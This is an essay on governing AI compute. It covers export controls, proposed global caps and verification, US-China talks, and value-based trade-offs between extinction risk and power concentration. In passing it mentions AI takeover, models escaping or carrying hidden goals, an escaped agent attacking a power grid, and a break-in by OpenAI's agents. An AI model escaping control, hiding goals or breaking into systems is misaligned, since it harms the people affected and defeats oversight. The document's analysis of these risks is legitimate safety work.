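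Benefit-sharing, in which leading companies or countries pass on some of what they gain from AI, could reach more people. If the world set aside 1% of the 16 million H100-equivalents it had at the end of 2025 for the 150 or so countries with almost no access to training compute, each would get about 1,070. That is enough to complete the same run of 10²⁵ operations in nine months. A small country could run a real research programme with that much compute, but it could not compete at the frontier.

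Sharing the results of AI work is easier than sharing chips, and often safer. A Linux patch protects a hospital in Kenya without giving anyone there a tool for attacking other hospitals. OpenAI has promised $1 billion to support defenders of critical infrastructure, enough to rent about 57,000 H100s for a year, or 3% of the compute it was using at the end of 2025. Such help can make countries safer without making them more powerful, because OpenAI still chooses which software to examine and whom to help.

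## Can compute controls slow every developer rather than only some?

A country that gets free security patches still depends on companies whose next model may be more dangerous than the last. Export controls don't stop those companies, because chips denied to one buyer tend to go to another. Slowing every developer would take a limit that applies to all of them. No group of governments has agreed to one, but several people have worked out what it might look like.

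### The main proposals

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The blogger Simon Willison reports 1,324 signatures, including those of Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to the text in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories warned that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier".

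The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the statement does not call for a pause. The signatories want there to be a way to slow development, but they leave open who would control it. Fortune (2026) finds the wording careful and slightly vague, which may be why employees of rival companies could all sign.

The US government can already slow individual American developers. Fortune reports that earlier in 2026 Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. But such orders don't bind foreign competitors.

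Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, had already proposed a way to slow AI development worldwide in *d/acc* (2025). Industrial AI chips would run only if they received new signatures each week from three international bodies. The same signatures would work for every chip, so nobody could keep one country's data centres running while shutting down another's. In an emergency, the bodies could cut the world's available compute by 90% or more for a year or two.

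This design would prevent most of the favouritism that a licensing key allows. But because the licence needs every signature, one refusal could stop AI everywhere, including in hospitals. The design also wouldn't stop the millions of chips already in data centres, which lack the necessary hardware.

Other proposals start with a treaty. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is a draft moratorium based partly on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes that the countries that make advanced chips set up an international agency. The agency and its members would agree on a compute limit, and the members would make it law. The agency could lower the limit as algorithms improved.

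The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers think that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would probably wipe out humanity. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose these rules:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
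| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Inspectors must approve the run and its methods in advance |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Banned |

The 10²⁴ limit is about a quarter of the compute used to train Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, and a seventieth of Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5. MIRI sets it this low partly because algorithms keep improving. If they became three times as efficient each year, a training run within the limit would match GPT-5 in just under four years. A single idea can also save a lot of compute at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed about sevenfold.

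The draft therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train. Governments would have to monitor people as well as machines. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, and suggest interviewing them, tracking where they work and placing auditors in some organisations.

### What would inspectors have to check?

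Inspectors would need to know where the chips are, how many there are and what they are running. MIRI's draft gives each country 120 days to register every cluster larger than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) and move it into a declared facility. A cluster of 16 could stay private, but it would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s, running at 40% of peak 16-bit speed, could complete a forbidden training run of 10²⁴ operations in about a month. Those 1,000 chips would be one in every 16,000 that existed at the end of 2025, so inspectors could account for almost all the world's chips and still miss a violation.

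But the same cluster would need more than five years for a training run the size of GPT-5's. Small-scale cheating is therefore unlikely to lead quickly to superintelligence, as long as the ban on research also works. If the research ban fails, small clusters become more dangerous every year.

Counting new chips is easier than finding existing ones. Inspectors could watch the few factories that make high-bandwidth memory and advanced processors, then track each chip to its data centre. To find existing chips, they would have to rely on sales records, electricity use, interviews with technicians and whistleblowers.

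Finding out what a chip is running is harder still. Current methods include stationing inspectors in data centres, filming the equipment and rerunning some of the operator's declared jobs to see whether the results match. A cruder method is for inspectors to insist on slow cables between chips. Training normally needs much faster connections than inference does, so the data centre could still run models for customers but could not train a large one.

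Software can help too. Ansari describes classifiers that used measurements such as power consumption and network traffic to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy. At that rate, inspectors who classified 10,000 jobs would get about 500 wrong. Nobody has systematically tested how well the method works when an operator tries to disguise a training run.

Ansari finds that the tools a treaty most needs, such as reliable counters inside the chips, are also the least mature. But chips that reveal tampering might be enough, even if they can't prevent it, provided governments respond when tampering is found. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, similarly uses over 23,000 seals to show whether anyone has interfered with material or equipment.

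Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic about verification. They expect a superintelligence project to be separate from the rest of the economy and easy to distinguish from civilian AI, as in other areas where arms control has worked. This doesn't describe today's developers very well. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute for research and half to serve customers, and the same chips can do both.

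AI agents that do research would make inspection even harder, because they improve AI through inference, which MIRI's draft mostly permits. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much. Judging by the July 2026 letter, many people inside the companies would now be less sure of that.

### How would a limit divide the remaining compute?

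A limit that applies to everyone can still favour some actors. Suppose three actors, A, B and C, have 60, 30 and 10 units of compute. They could agree on an absolute cap of 20 units each, halve what everyone has, or freeze everyone's holdings at their current level:

| Rule | A | B | C | Total | C's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit, today | 60 | 30 | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| Absolute cap of 20 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 50 | 20% |
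| Everyone halves | 30 | 15 | 5 | 50 | 10% |
| Freeze | 60 | 30 | 10 | 100 | 10% |

The absolute cap and the halving both remove 50 units, but A would much prefer the halving, while B and C would prefer the cap. C loses nothing under the cap and could later double its compute, which would raise the total to 60. An absolute cap therefore limits the largest actor's compute more reliably than the world's total.

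They would also have to define "actor". If A is a country and the cap applies to companies, A could divide its chips among three companies and keep all 60 units. The United States has at least five leading developers, so a cap on each company would suit it far better than a cap on each country.

A freeze takes nothing away from anyone, so it may be the easiest limit to negotiate. It also makes the leader's advantage last longer. At the growth rates used in Section 2, C is about eight months behind A. If nobody could add chips but algorithms still improved threefold a year, C would take about 20 months to reach A's present level. If the treaty also stopped algorithmic progress, C would never reach that level.

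MIRI's draft mixes these approaches. Its limit on new training runs is the same for everyone, but the owners of large data centres could keep their chips and use them to run existing models. A could therefore still run six times as many AI agents as C.

A company could also keep the models it had already trained. OpenAI could go on selling access to GPT-5, while a newcomer could legally use only about a seventieth as much compute to train a competitor. Open-weight models would help the newcomer somewhat, because 50 to 100 models had already exceeded the limit by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them.

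Governments have tried proportional limits before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the leading naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships and allowed Japan three tons of capital ships for every five that Britain and the United States were each allowed. Japanese naval leaders resented the ratio, and Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave the treaty. Unequal limits can produce real cuts, but they may last only as long as the weaker party accepts them.

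### Who inspects, and who punishes?

MIRI's draft treaty would put the United States and China in charge as the first members of an Executive Council, which would decide by consensus whether to change the treaty or admit other countries to the council. A French company that wanted to train a model with 10²³ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at its data centre, and either could refuse. France could recommend changes to the rules but would have no vote on them.

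The training limits would also apply to the two governments, but they would have protections that other members lacked. A country that suspected another of cheating could request a "challenge inspection", with access to the site within 24 hours. The council would have to approve this by consensus, so China or the United States could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft also permits lighter physical checks at facilities that matter for national security. Scher and colleagues admit that other members might find this unfair.

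Punishment would start with measures such as sanctions and visa bans. If those failed, a member could sabotage a data centre, seize its chips or bomb it, even in a country that had never signed the treaty. Other members would promise not to retaliate against an attack that followed the rules. The council would judge afterwards whether the attack was proportionate, but a council member that carried it out could presumably block a finding against itself.

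Such threats might work against a small country, but they are much less credible against China or the United States, which both have nuclear weapons. In practice, each would have to rely on its own intelligence agencies and on the other's fear that the treaty would collapse.

Scher and colleagues accept that their plan creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, but they think the present course is worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, they argue, perhaps one to ten people would control it. A treaty that prevented this would give two governments a veto over everyone else, but it could still keep power more widely spread than an AI race would, provided both governments obeyed the limits themselves.

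### Lessons from nuclear weapons

In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put the most dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority. No country could have vetoed punishment for a violation. The Americans would have given up their bombs only after the controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted them to disarm first, rejected the plan, and tested its own bomb in 1949. An AI leader that asked others to accept inspection while it kept its best models would probably meet a similar objection.

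The Non-Proliferation Treaty was more successful, although it treats countries unequally. States without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, they were promised access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear states agreed to negotiate towards disarmament, though all five still have their weapons. The treaty has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and North Korea left.

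A compute treaty could offer a similar bargain by supplying chips only to countries that accept inspection. Both Aguirre's proposal and MIRI's draft do this. Yet chips differ from nuclear material in ways that would make such a treaty harder to keep:

- The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb is roughly fixed, while better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability.
- Chips give off no radiation that could help inspectors find them.
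- Businesses use chips every day, so keeping them in a vault would be very expensive.
- A thief can copy a finished model, but not a kilogram of plutonium.

AI chips usually stay useful for only a few years. This helps inspectors, because control over new production would gradually become control over most of the world's useful compute.

Taiwan poses a diplomatic problem because it makes most advanced AI chips and China does not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangements. Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets IAEA inspectors in under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

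### What have the United States and China agreed to?

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Trump uses "super intelligence" as a general term for AI, so the name does not show that he wants to restrict superintelligence in MIRI's sense.

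In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them. He did not propose a cap on chips or training runs. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that in September Trump had been reluctant to introduce new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

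An incident channel could still help prevent a war if, say, an escaped AI agent attacked a Chinese power grid and Beijing suspected the US government. Talks about testing might also build some of the trust that a limit would need. MIRI's own plan begins with such confidence-building measures, but the two governments would have to go much further before any developer slowed down.

The Associated Press reported that on 29 September the American companies Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. They committed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, which could help a company notice that it was taking too much risk. But the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, and none of these commitments limits how much compute a company may use.

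Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the remaining problem, which is that American AI leaders think a slowdown may soon be necessary, but any laboratory that slowed down alone would risk falling behind. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, other countries might need a couple of years to catch up.

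### Do export controls make a general limit easier to reach?

Export controls help keep China short of advanced chips, so the United States could offer to sell it more in return for inspections. The controls also reduce the number of chips in China that inspectors would have to find. As long as most of the world's AI chips come from a few factories in friendly countries, a new agency would have a starting point for tracking production.

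But China has less reason to accept a freeze or a proportional cut while it is short of chips. Since 2022, the United States has received 72% of new AI compute and China about 10%, much like A and C in the example. A freeze would make permanent a gap that American policy helped to create. Chinese negotiators could reasonably demand an absolute cap, or wait until Huawei catches up. The controls also add to their distrust of American proposals, which would make a compromise harder.

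A separate Chinese supply chain would weaken one of the main advantages of governing compute. Inspectors can check TSMC's production only if TSMC and Taiwan cooperate, and they would also need cooperation from Huawei, SMIC and every new Chinese memory factory. Ansari warns that chip manufacturing may become less concentrated in roughly the time engineers need to develop good verification hardware.

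Smuggling is a more immediate problem. The gap between Epoch AI's low and high estimates of the compute smuggled into China is enough for 1,300 hidden clusters of 1,000 H100s each. Owners of smuggled chips have good reason to hide them, and would have less if they could have bought them legally.

The United States could try to solve this by letting Chinese companies keep smuggled chips if they register them, and by selling more chips to companies that accept inspection. This would reward past smuggling, and the president would have to be free to relax the controls. In December 2026, Congress was close to passing a ban on sales of Blackwell-class chips. The ban would make the offer harder to deliver, since those are the chips China wants most.

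## How does the verdict depend on what one values about the future?

A treaty that let the United States and China limit everyone's training runs might lower the chance of human extinction, but it might also raise the chance that those two governments end up running the world. Whether the treaty would be good on balance depends partly on facts and partly on what one wants from the future.

### Surviving and flourishing

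MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, sets out the trade-off with a simple formula for the expected value of the long-term future:

value ≈ S × F

S is the probability that humanity gets through this century without a catastrophe that destroys almost all of the future's value, such as extinction or a takeover by AI with worthless goals. F is the average value of the future if humanity avoids such a catastrophe, on a scale where 0 is no better than extinction and 1 is about the best that people could feasibly achieve. A policy's survival effect is the change it makes to S, and its trajectory effect is the change it makes to F.

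MacAskill thinks S is above 80% and F below 10%. He puts F so low because he expects that even a world most people would call a utopia could fall far short of what is possible. If S is 80% and F is 10%, eliminating all risk of catastrophe would add 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, while making every surviving future ideal would add 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which is 36 times as much.

That ratio compares two complete solutions, neither of which exists. MacAskill accepts that F is probably harder to improve than S, so he claims only that the two deserve roughly similar priority. Judging a particular chip policy requires knowing its effects on both.

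### A worked example

The numbers here are purely illustrative. Suppose S is 0.80 and F is 0.30, so the future's expected value is 0.24. A government considers a chip control that would raise S to 0.84 but give a few people more power. If F falls to 0.27, the new value is 0.84 × 0.27 = 0.227, which is a loss. If F falls only to 0.29, the value is 0.244, which is a gain. The control breaks even when F drops by

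0.30 − 0.24 / 0.84 = 0.014

or about 5% of its original value. That percentage depends only on S, so it would be the same with MacAskill's lower figure for F. If S started at 0.40 and the control raised it to 0.44, the break-even loss would be about 9%. Someone who thinks catastrophe is likely can therefore reasonably accept more damage to the quality of the future in exchange for the same four points of safety.

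Suppose the control lowers F only by making it more likely that a small group rules the world for good. Without the control, the chance of this is 10% if humanity survives. How much the control can raise that chance before it does more harm than good depends on how bad such rule would be:

| Value of a future under small-group rule | Break-even chance of such rule |
|---|---|
| 0.30, the same as other futures | No increase would cancel the gain |
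| 0.12 | About 17% |
| 0, as bad as extinction | About 14% |
| −0.30, much worse than extinction | About 12% |

Two people who agree about everything else could disagree about an export control because one expects a mediocre dictator and the other expects a monstrous one.

### Could a small group rule for ever?

Every dictator so far has been mortal and has needed other people to carry out orders. MacAskill argues that AI able to match humans at almost any task could remove both limits. A global ruler could train such an AI to enforce a constitution, give it control of police and military robots, and store copies in several places. The ruler could reload the original from time to time to check that later versions still had the same goals. Medicine might let the ruler live indefinitely, and the ruler could choose the values of the AI systems that did most of the world's work.

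The regime wouldn't need all of this at the start. If it could hold power for ten years, it might use them to develop the means to hold power for another 20, and then another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose a regime has a 10% chance of falling in its first period and that this chance halves in each later one. Its chance of never falling is

0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × … ≈ 81%

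If the risk stayed at 10%, the regime would have only a 12% chance of lasting twenty periods.

This requires far more reliable AI than anyone can build today, as the break-in by OpenAI's agents showed. But a treaty could last in the same way as a dictatorship. MacAskill points out that two countries could build their military and police AI to enforce an agreement between them, possibly forever. If they agreed on a bad limit on compute, it might then be as hard to remove as a dictator.

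### Would it be worse than the alternative?

After MacAskill summarised his proposals in Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, a reader asked why AI-enabled coups would be worse in expectation than the alternative. The question is fair, because dispersed power has also produced wars and slavery.

MacAskill expects the people who win absolute power to be more narcissistic, manipulative and sadistic than average. A dictator also never has to defend his values against critics, though moral progress often depends on such debate. Finally, a world with one ruler loses the benefits of trade between people with different values. If few people would aim at an excellent future, the ruler is unlikely to be one of them, and nobody else has anything to bargain with.

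*The value of moral diversity*, another Forethought essay, turns this last point into a model. Most powerful people in the model care only about nearby resources. A rare few would use distant galaxies in the best possible way, and other rare people would use them for something incompatible. These two groups share the distant resources, which hold nearly all of the potential value. If each group makes up one in 10,000 people, the expected share of that value with *N* randomly chosen powerholders is

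½ × [1 − (1 − 0.0002)^N]

This is 0.01% with one ruler, 1% with a hundred powerholders, 43% with 10,000 and 50% with a million. The essay also considers the risk that one powerful person might destroy everything. Across its models, the best number of powerholders is between 10,000 and a million, though its author suspects the true figure is higher.

The inputs are little more than guesses. The essay's estimate of the share of people with the right values and commitment ranges from one in four to one in a million. If the share were one in four, with as many opponents, a single ruler would achieve half as much as a large group, instead of a five-thousandth as much. The model also assumes that powerholders differ from one another as much as strangers do, but the members of a coup might be more alike, since they could all be colleagues.

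If the model is roughly right, the worst thing a chip policy could do is help a few dozen people escape everyone else's control. Moving power from China to the United States would matter much less, provided millions of Americans still shared it.

There are good objections to MacAskill's reasons. A takeover that depended on AI might reward technical foresight more than cruelty, so the winner might be no worse than average. AI might become so persuasive that it ruined public debate even where power was dispersed. And a wise ruler could ask critics and AI advisers to challenge his views.

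*Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* goes further and argues that most people would behave better if their power were secure. It attributes most of the harm done by past rulers to greed, fear and incompetence. In one Soviet region, for example, a party chief promised to triple meat production and slaughtered so many animals that he crippled later output. In the essay's view, a ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have no enemies to fear and could make everyone rich while giving up almost nothing. The essay puts the chance of a good outcome at 90–99%, but acknowledges that history offers only indirect evidence because no ruler has ever been so secure.

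Even these odds may not be good enough. In draft work, MacAskill gives bad things such as suffering about four to ten times as much weight as comparable good things. Suppose a terrible outcome contains as much suffering as a good one contains happiness. With a weight of ten and a 10% chance of the terrible outcome, the expected value is

0.90 × 1 − 0.10 × 10 = −0.10

With a 1% chance, it would be +0.89. The case for trusting a single ruler therefore depends on a small probability that nobody knows how to estimate.

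Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, compares human rule with rule by AI and leans towards thinking that a human takeover would be worse, though he calls the work a rough note. Developers train AI systems to be kind and honest, while evolution often rewarded selfishness. A human ruler might act from sadism or revenge, or make an enormous blunder that a highly capable AI would avoid. However, an AI that seized power would have shown that its training had failed in some important way. Davidson also expects future training to reward getting things done more than being kind, which might leave AI systems with drives that are worthless to people. A commenter on the LessWrong version recalled that earlier discussions had mostly reached the opposite conclusion.

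In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson ranked AI-enabled coups second in importance to AI takeover. This ranking is consistent with his note if he thinks AI takeover is more likely. If he is right about both, a national AI project that prevented an AI takeover by giving one leader total control might not preserve a future worth having.

### Survival first, or the whole future?

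The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "Maxipok" principle is to maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome, meaning one without an existential catastrophe. MacAskill suggests that someone who follows it might try only to raise S. On this view, an export ban is good if the leading country uses its lead to slow down, and bad if it provokes a war or a faster race. If none of these happens, the ban does little. General limits look much better than a ban, and a treaty run by two governments may be worth accepting.

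Even a view that puts survival first has to give some weight to who holds power. Bostrom defines existential catastrophe to include the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, which a bad enough dictatorship would cause. MacAskill similarly counts a coup as a failure to survive if it leaves the future almost worthless.

Someone who wants the greatest total welfare over the long run has to multiply S by F. Delay itself hardly matters to them, because ten years is a hundred-millionth of a billion-year future. A strict general limit is therefore attractive if it makes AI safer and is later lifted. An export ban could be good or bad by this standard, depending on whether the leading country would shape the future better than its rival and keep power dispersed at home.

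This view also gives a reason to discount survival gains. MacAskill imagines two equally likely worlds, one well run with an F of 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, the other badly run with an F of 1% and a 38% risk. If a policy prevented a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that the world was the badly run one. The future it saved is then worth only 1.9% on average, instead of the 10% expected beforehand. He thinks this kind of correlation between F and risk is likely but debatable.

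### What about people alive today?

MacAskill says that special obligations to people alive today generally favour work on survival. In the United States, the government values preventing one death at about $10 million. At that value, reducing the risk of everyone's death by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth

340 million people × 0.001 × $10 million = $3.4 trillion

to Americans alone. That is over three times what the world spends on AI chips and data centres in a year.

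But people alive today would also lose the most from delay. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect that advanced AI could greatly extend healthy lives. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a quarter of those deaths and a general limit delayed it by five years, 75 million more people would die. With eight billion people alive, the limit would have to reduce the risk of extinction by at least 0.9 percentage points to prevent more deaths than it caused.

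The four-point gain in the worked example would easily justify such a limit. A half-point cut in risk would not, though someone who cared about the next billion years might still want the limit. An exception for medical AI, which MIRI's draft treaty allows for, would reduce the disagreement. Export bans harm patients less than a general delay does, as long as companies sell the resulting medicines across borders, because hospitals need the medicines, not the chips used to discover them.

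### Avoiding extreme suffering

Some people care most about preventing futures with astronomical amounts of suffering (s-risks). They may think surviving futures contain more bad than good on average. In that case F is negative, and a higher chance of survival makes the expected value worse. With an F of −0.05, raising S from 0.80 to 0.84 lowers the expected value from −0.040 to −0.042. MacAskill assumes that F is positive, but he acknowledges that saving a particularly dangerous world could be bad for this reason.

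People with this concern judge a control by whether it makes the very worst futures less likely. They have strong reasons to fear a sadistic ruler, and so to oppose licensing keys or AI projects that one person could capture. But several hostile powers with advanced AI could threaten each other with terrible harm, so dispersing power isn't always safer. An export ban could reduce suffering by keeping a cruel regime weak, or increase it by making two powerful states more hostile toward each other.

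General limits would give people time to decide how to treat AI systems that might be able to suffer. Forethought suggests protecting their welfare by law, which would also slow AI development. The extra time would be valuable only if governments used it to address such questions, because merely postponing the creation of billions of mistreated digital minds would achieve little.

### Domination and pluralism

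The arguments so far are about how good a future each ruler would produce. Republican political philosophers such as Philip Pettit consider a person unfree if someone else can interfere with her at will, even if he is kind and never does. They would therefore object even to a good dictator. In the AXRP interview, Davidson also called coups unjust as a process, apart from how badly the new rulers might govern. MacAskill's formula doesn't account for these objections, and he says he does not discuss whether a great future requires a just process.

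*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* uses "extreme risk" only for "enduring and severe global disempowerment of the majority of people", but domination can be much milder. A Brazilian laboratory that needs an American licence for its chips depends on another government's goodwill even if it always gets the licence. This dependence counts against selective restrictions, though they may still prevent worse domination by an autocracy. General limits are better only if the people they bind have a say in the rules. MIRI's council would not give France that say. A law that lets courts and auditors hold large developers to account would meet the condition, because people would otherwise be subject to those companies' unchecked power.

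Pluralists want many centres of power and many moral outlooks to survive, partly because they doubt that anyone yet knows what the best future is. MacAskill has a similar aim. He would rather reach "viatopia", a state of the world with very little existential risk in which many moral views can flourish and society decides carefully where to go next, than commit to any particular utopia. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democracies and keeping the best AI available to many parties.

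It is unclear whether a pluralist should count an autocracy as one of the many centres of power, because it adds a different set of values to the world but suppresses variety among its own people. A permanent settlement that gave each great power its own share of the world would preserve pluralism between governments while leaving millions of people under rulers they could not remove. A pluralist might therefore support controls that stop autocracies from becoming dominant, but would oppose using them to make the United States dominant.

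*New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration* states this attitude unusually frankly. Its author, Rose Hadshar, knows the arguments that a dictator might turn out well, but is most persuaded by common sense and a dislike of a universe with one dominant actor. She calls this reasoning "very woolly", but it is a reasonable response to models whose results can change several thousandfold depending on a single guess.

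### Which versions work on most views?

The same instrument can look good or bad depending on its design. The ratings below are judgements based on the arguments above:

| Version | Verdict across the six views | Belief most likely to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Reports, audits and incident duties for the largest developers | Good on nearly all | Compliance costs would drive out challengers |
| Location checks with no power to shut chips off | Mildly good on most | Officials would soon add a shut-off |
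| Export ban that expires unless renewed and that China can ease by accepting inspections | Good on most | China would see the offer as a trick and race harder |
| Open-ended export ban to secure an American lead | Divided | The leader would slow down, and American power would stay dispersed |
| Chip licences that one government controls | Bad on most | Catastrophe is near and nothing else could prevent it |
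| Temporary cap on the largest training runs, with many states voting on the rules | Good on most | Hidden training runs would defeat it |
| Permanent limit run by two governments | Divided | Superintelligence is close and probably lethal |
| Publishing the weights of the most capable models | Divided | Defenders would adapt faster than attackers |

The instruments that perform best reduce both the danger from AI and the danger from its owners. An auditor who looks for hidden goals in a model may find some that arose by accident and others that an executive put there. Strong security makes it harder for a model to escape and for insiders to tamper with it. By contrast, the verdict on a single national project depends on whether one fears losing control of AI more than one fears a coup.

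An expiry date helps on almost every view, because a mistake then lasts for years rather than forever. Thomas Jefferson thought every law should lapse after 19 years, since "the earth belongs always to the living generation". Forethought cites a more recent example, Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones five years later and put those into force after another four. Other countries were more willing to join because the first terms were temporary. A compute treaty could work the same way, although a developer might wait for a limit to expire.

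Sharing benefits makes selective restrictions easier to defend. Forethought argues that a country should prefer 80% of very large gains to an 80% chance of all of them and a 20% chance of none. Promising rivals a share would also leave more than one group with the resources to pursue its values.

A measure that almost everyone can accept may still be too weak. If audits raised S from 0.80 to 0.805 and left F at 0.30, the future's value would rise by 0.0015. The stricter control in the worked example would raise it by 0.0036 if F fell to 0.29, but lower it by 0.013 if F fell to 0.27. Someone sure that F would fall only to 0.29 should prefer the stricter control. Someone who thought the two outcomes equally likely should prefer the audits, unless they cared only about survival.
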